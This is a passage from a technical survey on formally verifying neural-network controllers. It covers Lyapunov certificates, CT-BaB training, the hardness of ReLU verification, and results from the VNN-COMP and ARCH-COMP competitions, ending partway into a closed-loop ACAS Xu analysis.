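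Yang and colleagues replaced the solver with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from many random states and moves each one in small steps in the direction that increases the violation, keeping it inside the box. A graphics processor can do this for thousands of states at once. PGD can miss violations, but it is only used to guide training. After training, the sound verifier α,β-CROWN checks the result using branch-and-bound with linear bounds.

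The verifier also gives priority to cutting boxes at the target, where the condition comes closest to failing. This can help in the cart example with V = |x|, because the bend in |x| would loosen the bound on a box that contains both positive and negative positions. With κ = 0.1, linear formulas on the box from 0 to 1 give 0.8x − 0.9x = −0.1x, which is never positive. One box is then enough to prove the condition all the way to the centre, which is impossible with intervals and V = x², however many boxes are used.

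Yang and colleagues also changed the condition. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box B and then took the largest set V < ρ that fits inside it. This demands a proof even for corners of the box from which the controller may be unable to recover. Their version requires each state in B to satisfy at least one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state lies outside the claimed region.
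- V falls by the required fraction, and the next state is still in B.

The new condition also allows larger regions. Suppose a controller multiplies both coordinates by 0.9 at each step. Let V = x² + y², and let B be the square where x and y are both between −1 and 1. Every trajectory that starts in the square stays there and converges to the origin, and the new condition certifies the whole square. Earlier methods could certify only the largest circle inside it, which covers 79% of its area, because a larger circle would extend beyond B.

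The new condition was essential for a 2D quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has to hover. Under the old condition, PGD kept finding counterexamples throughout training, so there was nothing to verify. Training succeeded with the new condition, and verification took 1.1 hours.

Yang and colleagues then removed the assumption that the controller receives the full state. In one task it receives only a pendulum's angle, and in another only the distances a quadrotor measures along six lidar rays. A second network, the observer, estimates the state from these measurements. The proof must also cover the observer's errors, which doubles the number of variables. The pendulum has four instead of two, and the quadrotor, which only has to hold its height, has eight instead of four. Yang and colleagues believe these were the first formal neural certificates for such controllers. The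 quadrotor's proof took 8.9 hours.

They also found an error in an earlier tool by Wu and colleagues. For an aircraft with six state variables, the tool was supposed to leave out only a small box around the target, where every variable is within 0.1 of zero. Its code instead left out every state in which any variable was within 0.1 of zero, almost half of the region. After Wu and colleagues fixed this, their training no longer succeeded on that aircraft.

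### CT-BaB: training on boxes instead of points

Removing counterexamples fixes violations at individual states, but it doesn't make the network easy to bound, so the verifier may need hours of splitting to prove a condition that already holds. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces CT-BaB, a system that trains on the bounds.

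CT-BaB measures the violation at a state x by

g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), max(0, V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + h(x′)}

Here h(x′) is the total distance, summed over the variables, by which the next state lies outside B. The first part of the minimum is zero or negative when x is outside the claimed region S. The second part is zero when V falls enough and the next state stays in B. If g is at most zero everywhere in B, the system is stable throughout S.

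For each box of states, linear bounds give a number ḡ that g can't exceed anywhere in the box. Gradient descent changes the weights of the controller and V to lower ḡ. Training works as follows:

1. Cut B into a grid of boxes, usually between 10,000 and 60,000.
2. Compute ḡ for the boxes in batches of 30,000, and after each batch take a gradient step that lowers the positive values.
3. After each pass through the boxes, cut every box with a positive ḡ in half.
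4. Repeat from step 2 with the new list.

CT-BaB chooses which variable to cut along by trying each one, adding up the training losses of the two halves, and making the cut with the lowest total. In ART's radar example, the losses add up to 15/√2 for cutting the speed range and 21/√2 for cutting the angle range. CT-BaB would therefore cut the speed range, as ART does using its estimate from gradients. Trying every cut takes more computation, but most boxes soon have a proof and need no further cuts, and a graphics processor can handle the rest in parallel.

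As in ART, boxes stay on the list even after they have a proof. The loss also includes the worst violation that PGD finds in each box, with a weight of 0.0001. This helps remove real violations early, so that the rest of training can go mainly towards tightening the bounds.

Training doesn't have to verify every box, because the verifier α,β-CROWN splits the remaining ones further after training ends. α,β-CROWN would normally start from the whole of B and probably split it differently, so Shi and colleagues changed it to load the boxes from training. The proof remains sound because these boxes cover all of B and α,β-CROWN still has to verify each one.

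### Keeping the region from shrinking to nothing

Making V larger than ρ almost everywhere is an easy way to reduce every ḡ to zero, because the claimed region then contains almost no states and the condition hardly applies anywhere. For the cart, V = 1000x² with ρ = 1 gives a region only about 6 centimetres wide, and a controller could fail everywhere outside it without violating the condition.

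CT-BaB prevents this with an extra loss. At each training step, it draws random states from B and computes the fraction where V is below ρ. While that fraction is smaller than a target set by the user, the loss penalizes states where V is too high, which pushes V down and enlarges the region. Like ART's accuracy loss, this term discourages useless solutions that would easily satisfy the property.

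Yang and colleagues handle the problem by choosing states that the region should cover. At first they take these states from the region of an LQR controller, so the method needs a conventional solution to start from. CT-BaB needs only the target share, which is the only setting that Shi and colleagues adjusted for each system. They used 60% to 90% for the pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle, and 10% for the other systems.

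### The two methods on the same systems

The table compares the counterexample method of Yang and colleagues with CT-BaB. The size of a region is its volume in the state space, which Shi and colleagues estimated by counting grid points. A dash means that Yang and colleagues have no model for that system.

| System | Variables | Verification, Yang | Verification, CT-BaB | Region, Yang | Region, CT-BaB | Training, CT-BaB |
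|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 239 | 505 | 1.7 min |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 25 s | 2.2 s | 187 | 458 | 11.0 min |
| Pendulum, state estimated | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 6.26 | 12.23 | 11.8 min |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 18.3 | 20.8 | 3.3 min |
| Path tracking, narrow steering limit | 2 | 34 s | 3.6 s | 10.5 | 14.0 | 14.9 min |
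| CartPole | 4 | – | 2.7 s | – | 1.35 | 48.7 min |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 16 s | – | 47.0 | 1 h |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1.5 h |
| 2D quadrotor, state estimated | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 h |

With CT-BaB, verification is faster and the region is larger wherever both methods have results. For the quadrotor with a known state, verification is 80 times faster and the region is 16 times larger. With an estimated state, verification is 11 times faster and the region is 164 times larger.

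These volumes make the gain look larger than it would be in practice. In six dimensions, a region 1.6 times as wide in every direction has about 16 times the volume, and in eight dimensions, a region 1.9 times as wide has about 164 times the volume. CT-BaB's region fills 88% of the surrounding box for the pendulum with a strong motor, but only about 1% for the quadrotor with a known state and about 0.1% with an estimated state. Both quadrotor figures are far below the 10% target, so the penalty for small regions was presumably still active when training ended.

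The faster verification comes partly from training and partly from reusing the boxes. When α,β-CROWN started from the whole of B, verifying the quadrotor with a known state took 144 seconds, far less than 1.1 hours. Loading the boxes reduced this to 49 seconds. Without the boxes, the verifier hadn't finished after 12 hours on the quadrotor with an estimated state, so CT-BaB has a proof for that system only because it reuses them.

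Training on boxes takes longer, however. Yang and colleagues' method needs about eight minutes to train either quadrotor controller, while CT-BaB needs 1.5 or 2 hours. Counting both training and verification, CT-BaB is slower for the known state (1.51 hours against 1.24) and faster for the estimated state (2.8 hours against 9.02). Among the smaller systems, it is several times faster for the pendulum with a strong motor and for path tracking with a wide steering limit, but slower for the pendulum with an estimated state. CT-BaB's main advantages are therefore its larger regions and its speed on the hardest system, where verification takes up most of the other method's total time.

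The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The verification times for Yang and colleagues match those in their own paper, so they may have been measured on different hardware. The published boxes also differ, since Yang and colleagues limit the quadrotor's tilt to π/2 and Shi and colleagues to π. CT-BaB also adds a new loss for enlarging the region, and no experiment separates the effect of this loss from that of training on bounds.

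The number of boxes grew far more on the larger systems than on the pendulum. For the pendulum with a strong motor, training began with 58,080 boxes and ended with 68,686, almost all of which already had a proof. For the quadrotor with a known state, training began with 46,336 boxes and ended with 29 million, of which 4.4% had no proof yet. With an estimated state, training ended with 20 million boxes, of which 6% had no proof yet, and the verifier examined 2.7 billion boxes to finish.

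All this computation goes into very small networks. The controllers have two or four layers of eight neurons, and the quadrotor's has fewer than 150 weights and biases. For the pendulum with a known state and for path tracking, V contains a network with layers of 16, 16 and 8 neurons. For the other systems, including the quadrotor, V is a quadratic function with a trained matrix, not a neural network. Both methods use these designs.

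### Why counterexamples worked here but not in ART's comparison

Training on counterexamples was enough for all of Yang and colleagues' controllers, but most of the ACAS Xu networks in ART's comparison stayed unsafe when trained that way. One difference is that an ACAS Xu counterexample doesn't include the correct answer, whereas for a counterexample to the Lyapunov condition we can calculate how much V fails to fall. The gradient of that amount shows how to change every weight to reduce it.

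The stability methods can also remove a violation in more ways, by changing the controller's action, changing the shape of V, or leaving the state out of the region. An ACAS Xu network, by contrast, has to meet a fixed requirement over a fixed set of inputs while matching thousands of labelled examples. Yang and colleagues have no labels to match, and they use PGD to find counterexamples in large batches.

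But counterexamples don't help much when the requirement covers states that no available controller and certificate can handle, as the quadrotor's failure under the old condition shows. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* that without a good starting point, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. The paper notes that earlier methods relied on carefully tuned starting controllers, from LQR or reinforcement learning.

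CT-BaB's main idea is to alternate between training on bounds and splitting regions, as ART does, although Shi and colleagues don't cite ART. They apply it to a closed loop, where training can change V, which is part of the property, as well as the controller.

CT-BaB's most useful addition is probably the handover to a verifier. ART has to reach zero loss by training alone, which it failed to do on its collision dataset. CT-BaB can stop training with more than a million boxes unproved and still get a complete proof, because α,β-CROWN can keep splitting boxes without changing the weights. CT-BaB can also handle far more regions than ART, whose settings for ACAS Xu allowed at most 25,000, about a thousandth of the number CT-BaB reached on the quadrotor. If the final verification fails, Shi and colleagues suggest training for longer, but they expect that the method may still not work for systems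 with too many variables.

### Finding the whole region of attraction

An ordinary Lyapunov function may prove only a small part of the region of attraction. Li and colleagues aim for the whole region with a result known as Zubov's theorem. It concerns a function W that is zero at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, and approaches 1 at the region's edge. If W also satisfies

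Ẇ(x) = −Ψ(x) · (1 − W(x))

for some function Ψ that is positive away from the target, the states where W is below 1 are exactly the region of attraction.

For example, if x changes at the rate −x + x³, it returns to zero when it starts between −1 and 1 and diverges when it starts beyond those points. The rate of change of W = x² is 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), which matches the equation with Ψ = 2x². W equals 1 exactly at −1 and 1, the true edge of the region.

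Li and colleagues train V to behave like W. Random samples would rarely help on larger systems, since the region the team eventually found for CartPole filled less than 1% of the training box. So they use gradients to pick some states inside the current estimate of the region and others where V is close to 1. They also enlarge the box whenever a converging run goes outside it. Once the controller works from nearly everywhere in the estimated region, a round of CEGIS removes the remaining violations.

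They report regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. On the systems they could verify, an extended α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. In their design, V isn't exactly zero at the target, so the proof leaves out a small set around the target.

### Certificates that are easier to check

Other recent work builds some of the conditions into the certificate, so they don't need to be verified. In one design that Ledesma Martin and Pauli test, V is half the squared distance between G(x) and G(0), where G is a network that multiplies every distance by a factor between two positive constants, μ and ν. V is therefore zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights, and the only condition left to prove is that V falls.

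The two factors also limit the shape of the region. If ν is twice μ, a set of the form V < ρ can extend at most twice as far from the target in one direction as in another, so it cannot closely match a long, thin region of attraction. Ledesma Martin and Pauli still train on counterexamples from PGD, starting from an LQR controller, and check each cell with a mixed-integer solver. They then enlarge the certified region by checking successive rings around it, without retraining.

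*PolarNet* (2026) builds in a stronger property, that V has a single minimum and no other flat points. Without it, gradient descent can produce a V with a dip away from the target. V can't fall in continuous time at the bottom of such a dip, so the proof would fail there. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) limits how sharply the network can bend and uses those limits to get tighter bounds for branch-and-bound, since intervals often give useless bounds over large domains.

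*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) still uses CEGIS. It trains controllers that adapt to a changing system parameter, so each counterexample consists of a state and a parameter value. The first of its two stages ends when violations occur in fewer than 1% of cases and the list of counterexamples has stopped growing.

Controllers trained with CT-BaB are now also used to test verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) both include a benchmark where verifiers must prove the Lyapunov condition for a quadrotor over random regions of states where V lies between two values. So that verifiers would not have to handle the sines and cosines in the equations of motion, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate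 them. A proof on this benchmark therefore applies to the approximating network, and would extend to the original equations only with a bound on the approximation error.

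## Why proofs become expensive as networks and state spaces grow

CT-BaB needed up to 0.8 hours to verify controllers with at most four layers of eight neurons, while other verifiers have proved properties of image classifiers with over a hundred million weights in minutes. Network size therefore can't be the only thing that determines how long a proof takes. The time also depends on how loose the verifier's bounds are and how many input variables the proof has to cover.

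### Every undecided neuron doubles the cases

A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Fixing which neurons are on makes the network a linear formula, and a standard solver can then quickly find out whether any input in the region violates the property. But n neurons can be on or off in 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons.

A better method probably can't avoid this growth in computing time in every case. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* notes that verification is NP-complete even in simple cases. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also give fast solutions to a large class of other problems that nobody yet knows how to solve quickly.

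One of these problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each with three parts. An example with two clauses is

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

A small network can encode this question. It has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true. Each clause gets one neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

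ReLU(1 − a − b − c) and ReLU(a + b − c − 1)

The network's first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Two more neurons per variable detect fractional values. For a variable a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The second output, y₂, is the sum of these differences. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that could quickly decide whether such an input exists for every network of this kind would also solve 3-SAT quickly, even though the networks have only one hidden layer.

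VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers of single networks, includes a benchmark of this kind called SAT ReLU. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the benchmark's designer took the idea from building blocks in the *Reluplex* paper. It contains 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable formulas, each with up to 100 variables. The verifier PyRAT found solutions to all 50 solvable formulas but proved only nine of the others unsolvable. A solution is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists has to rule out every combination of values. When the verifier Marabou writes such a proof for others to check, it produces a tree of cases whose size can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

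Three other verifiers (α,β-CROWN, CORA and NeuralSAT) solved all 100 formulas. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, so the verifiers can't have tried them one by one. NP-completeness describes the worst case and doesn't determine how hard a typical network is to verify. In 2025, three verifiers also solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within 116 seconds each, although some of these problems had once taken days.

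Typical problems are easier partly because many neurons stay on or stay off throughout the region. For example, a neuron whose input stays between 1 and 3 is always on. A good bound can also rule out a huge number of on/off combinations at once.

Another VNN-COMP benchmark, ReluSplitter, removes the first of these advantages. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer neurons that are always on or always off. For example, a value z between 1 and 3 equals

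2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

and both of these neurons can be on or off. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the problems, PyRAT 35% and nnenum 11%, although nnenum had solved every ACAS Xu problem. The benchmark also includes networks that nobody rewrote, and some come from harder image tasks, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rewriting. Still, the construction shows that two networks can compute the same function and differ in how hard they are to verify.

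### Why loose bounds multiply the work

Intervals can get looser with every layer. Suppose two layers compute

s = x + y and d = x − y, then (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2

Suppose one layer computes s = x + y and d = x − y, and the next computes (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2, which are x and y again. If x and y both lie in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for s and d, and then [−2, 2] for the two results. After ten such pairs of layers, the bound is 1,024 times too wide. Cutting each input's range into 1,024 pieces would give about a million boxes, and the bound for each box would still be as wide as the true range for the whole region.

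In a ReLU network, linear bounds become loose only at the ReLUs. The triangle that encloses an undecided ReLU (one that can be on or off) is the smallest convex shape containing all of its possible input-output pairs. A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A verifier that encloses each neuron separately in a convex shape therefore cannot get tighter bounds than the triangle gives.

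This limit can be expensive. Take the function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between −1 and 1. It is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5, and stays there. The triangle for the first neuron allows values up to (x + 1)/2. At x = 0.5 this is 0.75, while the second neuron can be 0, so the verifier's bound on f is 0.75 instead of 0.5. Splitting the range at zero fixes this, because the first neuron is then always off in one half and always on in the other.

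Suppose a network has 60 inputs, applies f to each, and adds up the results. The true maximum is 30, but the triangles give an upper bound of 45. To prove that the sum never exceeds 30, the verifier has to split inputs. Each input it hasn't split adds 0.75 to the bound, so the proof fails in any piece where more than 40 inputs remain unsplit. Every piece therefore needs splits in at least 20 inputs, which makes at least 2²⁰ pieces, or about a million. With 150 inputs, there would be at least 2⁵⁰ pieces, or about 10¹⁵.

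The problem is easy to solve by finding the maximum of each copy of f separately and adding the maximums. The extra computation comes entirely from bounding neurons one at a time. Verifiers can reduce this computation with cutting planes, extra inequalities that link several neurons. Here, adding ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5 for each input would complete the proof without any splits. α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes to tighten its bounds, but it has to find useful ones among a huge number of possibilities.

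Interval bound propagation showed that even the loosest bounds can train good classifiers, so a network doesn't always have to be trained with the tightest bounds available. Looser bounds may work well because tighter ones can change abruptly as the weights change.

A verifier that uses linear bounds needs a lower line for each undecided ReLU. A common rule chooses between the lines 0 and z, where z is the neuron's input, and takes the one that encloses the smaller area. It picks 0 if the input's range extends further below zero than above it, and z otherwise. Suppose the network computes ReLU(x + b) for x between −1 and 1. With b = −0.01, the rule picks 0, and the lower bound on the output is 0. With b = 0.01, it picks z, and the lower bound is −0.99. Increasing b by 0.02 therefore moves the bound by almost 1, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. Interval arithmetic gives a lower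 bound of 0 in both cases.

Jumps like this can mislead gradient descent, so a bound that is better for checking a finished network may be worse for training one. CT-BaB shows that linear bounds can work well in training, at least for very small networks. Its splitting also leaves fewer undecided neurons in each region.

### Cells multiply with every variable

Splitting the input region tightens any of these bounds, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 100,000 pieces for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 10¹² for the twelve state variables of a quadrotor. A computer that checked a million pieces per second would take a tenth of a second for ACAS Xu, more than 11 days for the quadrotor, and about three million years for a system with 20 variables.

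Practical verifiers split only where a proof fails, so they don't build the whole grid. This makes input splitting a good choice for most controllers in the earlier sections, which have between two and eight variables, and it means that tighter bounds reduce the number of cells. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, two tools that prove properties of closed loops, both verified the same controller for Tora, the cart on a spring. CROWN-Reach cut the starting region into 12 boxes and took 2.9 seconds, while JuliaReach cut it into 240 and took 66 seconds. JuliaReach also processed its boxes one after another, which probably explains part of the difference in time.

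Splitting the inputs is impractical for camera images. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and cutting each number's range once gives 2³⁰⁷² cells, or about 10⁹²⁵. Verifiers for larger networks therefore tend to split on whether a neuron is on or off. PyRAT, for example, splits inputs for small networks and neurons for larger ReLU networks. But the number of neuron combinations is again exponential, so splitting on neurons works only if most neurons are already fixed on or off, or if a few splits are enough.

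The regions in image benchmarks are small for this reason. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a network has to recognize an object while a robot's camera moves slightly, typically by a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems, but a proof for such a small movement covers far less than the motion of a robot driving through a room.

Another approach replaces the image with the few numbers that produced it. In the cGAN benchmark, one network generates a picture of a vehicle on a road from a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network has five inputs, although some versions have 68 million weights. Three verifiers solved all 21 problems in 2025. A similar benchmark for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera has four inputs, and six verifiers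 solved all 60 of its problems. These proofs cover only pictures that the generating network can produce, which may differ from real camera images.

### Making a finished network smaller

CEGAR can also reduce the number of neurons, by verifying a smaller abstract network in place of the original. To build that network, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production* uses an existing method from the verifier CORA. It computes an interval for every neuron over the input region, then removes groups of neurons whose intervals are similar. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes

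2h₁ + h₂ − h₃

where h₂ lies in [0.9, 1.0] and h₃ in [0.95, 1.05]. The difference h₂ − h₃ then lies in [−0.15, 0.05]. The method removes both neurons and replaces their contribution with this interval, so the next layer receives 2h₁ plus some unknown number between −0.15 and 0.05.

The smaller network no longer records how h₂ and h₃ depend on the input. If h₂ and h₃ always rise and fall together, a difference of −0.15 can't occur, and any violation that requires that difference is spurious. The verifier then has to use a larger, more precise network.

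*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* adds a proof that an independent program can check. One part of the proof shows that the property holds for the smaller network, and the other shows that the smaller network covers everything the original can do. A proof tree can double in size with each undecided neuron, so removing 20 such neurons could make the tree about a million times smaller if each one had doubled its size. The paper describes work in progress and leaves the evaluation for later, so these savings are expected but not yet measured.

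Merging also works better over small input regions. Around a single image, many neurons barely change, so replacing them with narrow intervals loses little precision. Over a controller's whole state space, neurons may vary widely, and the verifier would have to restore most of them. Controllers also tend to be small, so there are fewer neurons to remove.

### What verifiers can prove about single networks

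In VNN-COMP, each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The time limits for one benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. In 2025, ACAS Xu problems had 116 seconds each, and the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT problems had 100 seconds.

The table shows results for α,β-CROWN, which won in 2025. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

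| Benchmark | Task | Weights | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| cGAN | Generating and judging road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
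| TinyImageNet | Classifying small images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| ViT | Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The ViT networks have about a thousandth as many weights as the largest cGAN network, yet more than a third of their problems went unsolved. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition. But some of these problems allow only a single pixel to change, so the input region has far fewer dimensions than the image. There were also only 18 problems, so the six-hour limit allowed an average of 20 minutes for each.

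The shares also depend on which problems the designers chose. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT, they removed problems that simple linear bounds can already solve. For ViT, they also removed most of those with an easily found counterexample. A random selection would have given higher shares. A problem that stays unsolved after 100 seconds might still be solved with more time, since verifying a single property can take days.

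α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems (95%) in the 16 benchmarks of the competition's main part. The 124 unsolved problems were all image classification problems, with between 784 and 9,408 inputs. In the additional benchmarks, it failed on image tasks, but also on 49 ReluSplitter problems and six problems about electrical power networks. It solved the six aerospace problems with the largest inputs, about 1.2 million numbers each, but only by finding counterexamples, so these results don't show whether it can produce proofs at that scale.

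One tool, NNV, appeared to do much better on CIFAR-100, where it reported proving 190 properties. But NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so these results can't count as proofs in the sense used here. When the organizers allowed for tiny rounding errors in checking counterexamples, 19 of the 190 claims turned out to be wrong.

The leading tools have become more alike. Most now compute linear bounds on a graphics processor and combine them with branch-and-bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place again. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but doesn't use branch-and-bound, came ninth. Its developer built it to find out which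 problems need more than these two methods.

The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems, with an average time limit of about two and a half minutes. Several new benchmarks involve properties that compare two inputs or two networks, such as whether an ACAS Xu network's output always moves in the same direction as one of its inputs. The problems have become more varied, but the largest network was still VGGNet16, from a 2022 benchmark.

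### What verifiers can prove about closed loops

The networks are much smaller when the proof has to cover how a controller and its system behave over time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of tools for such proofs, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks in 2026. No controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and no system had more than 12 state variables.

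The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove some of the properties. A dash means the tool reported no result.

| System | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, training on sets | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
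| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Smaller region only |
| CartPole | 4 | Smaller region only | Not proved | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Not proved | – | Smaller region only |

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so it solves a slightly different problem and can reach a different answer. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller meets the requirement, but immrax found a violation because the controller does fail when it acts continuously.

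The quadrotor must climb to about one metre and stay there, and the proof covers five seconds of flight. Six of its 12 variables start at exactly zero, so the starting region has only six dimensions, which makes the task easier than it would be with 12. CROWN-Reach cut this region into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a region a hundredth as wide in each of the six directions, which has a trillionth of the volume. CORA took 33 seconds for the full region. It represents sets of states with curved shapes called polynomial zonotopes, which presumably fit the quadrotor's motion better.

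The computation needed for a proof grows quickly with the size of the starting region. If a tool needs 1,024 boxes of a certain size, doubling the region's width in all six directions would raise that to 65,536. If the other six variables could also vary, and the tool cut each of their ranges in half, the number of boxes would again grow by a factor of 64.

CartPole has only four variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the proof has to cover ten seconds, so the overestimates can build up over 500 steps. CORA succeeded only after reducing each side of the starting region to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the benchmark hard for most tools.

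Nobody proved the docking benchmark for its full starting region that year or the year before. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the spacecraft's distance. The controller probably matters too, since ReachECO succeeded on a similar task with a controller that chooses one action per cell.

The navigation benchmark tests the effect of the controller more directly. A robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds, using one of two controllers of the same size. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster, and CROWN-Reach split the starting region into 25 boxes for it instead of 640. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller. These results agree with those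 for ART and CT-BaB, although a single pair of controllers can't show how large the benefit usually is.

The benchmarks didn't change between 2025 and 2026, and the tools proved essentially the same properties in both years. The main improvement was speed. For example, JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, mostly because of reworked software libraries. These speedups haven't extended the proofs to larger systems.

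### The distance to language models

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16, the largest network in VNN-COMP. Some later language models have more than a trillion.

The gap is wider for networks designed like language models, which are transformers and combine their inputs through attention. The ViT networks are the closest match in the table above, and GPT-3 has about two million times as many weights. To make verification easier, their designers kept the ViT networks narrow, gave them only two or three layers, and replaced one standard operation. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 75 of 200 problems unsolved, and every problem allowed only tiny changes to one small image.

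VNN-COMP also includes a text benchmark, safeNLP. One of its two networks recognizes when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognizes medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the network being verified classifies using a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. For each sentence, the designers generated variations with the same meaning and found the smallest box containing their lists of numbers. The network should classify every point in the box correctly.

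α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems within 20 seconds each. It proved 433 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 647. The designers suggest that verified networks of this size could filter the inputs of larger systems. But the proof starts from the 30 numbers, so it doesn't cover the language model that produced them or any rephrasing whose numbers fall outside the box.

### What a black box avoids

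Trainify and the shield of Zhu and colleagues don't analyse the network's weights, so they avoid the exponential number of neuron combinations. They still need bounds on the system's motion, and these bounds can be loose. The number of cells or polynomial terms also still grows quickly with the number of variables.

A tool can avoid both bounds and cells by only sampling the network, but then it can't prove that a property holds. SobolBox, a VNN-COMP entrant, runs the network on evenly spread inputs, then searches for violations near the inputs that produced the most extreme outputs. If it finds none, it may report that the property holds, which its developer acknowledges is unsound. It answered all 32 problems correctly on a benchmark whose networks have two inputs. On safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs, nearly half of its claims that a property held were wrong when the organizers allowed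 for rounding errors.

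## What a proof leaves uncovered

A controller with a valid proof can still be unsafe. The proved property may not be the one that matters, the program on the machine may round numbers that the verifier treated as exact, or the machine may not move as its equations predict.

### ACAS Xu in closed loop

The ten standard ACAS Xu properties cover only single outputs, but in flight the aircraft gets a new advisory every second, and each advisory helps determine which network runs next.

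One property forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Suppose that in this situation, the network that runs after a strong left turn always advises a strong right turn, and the network that runs after a strong right turn always advises a strong left. Both networks satisfy the property, but the aircraft keeps turning three degrees one way and three degrees back, so it roughly holds its course and flies into the intruder.

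Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the original networks prevent collisions over the system's whole operating range. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. A near mid-air collision occurs if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The analysis assumes favourable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are exact, and the aircraft follows every advisory perfectly and at once. A real system has to handle much more, but it should at least be safe under these conditions.

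The method rounds the state before passing it to the network, at first to the nearest 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. As in Trainify, this leaves finitely many inputs, so the verifier can simply run the network on each one. The search then works backwards from the collisions:

1. Cut the set of all possible collisions into pieces. The coarsest rounding gives 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each piece, compute the exact set of states the aircraft could have been in one second earlier. This is possible because the equations of motion are linear while the advisory stays the same.
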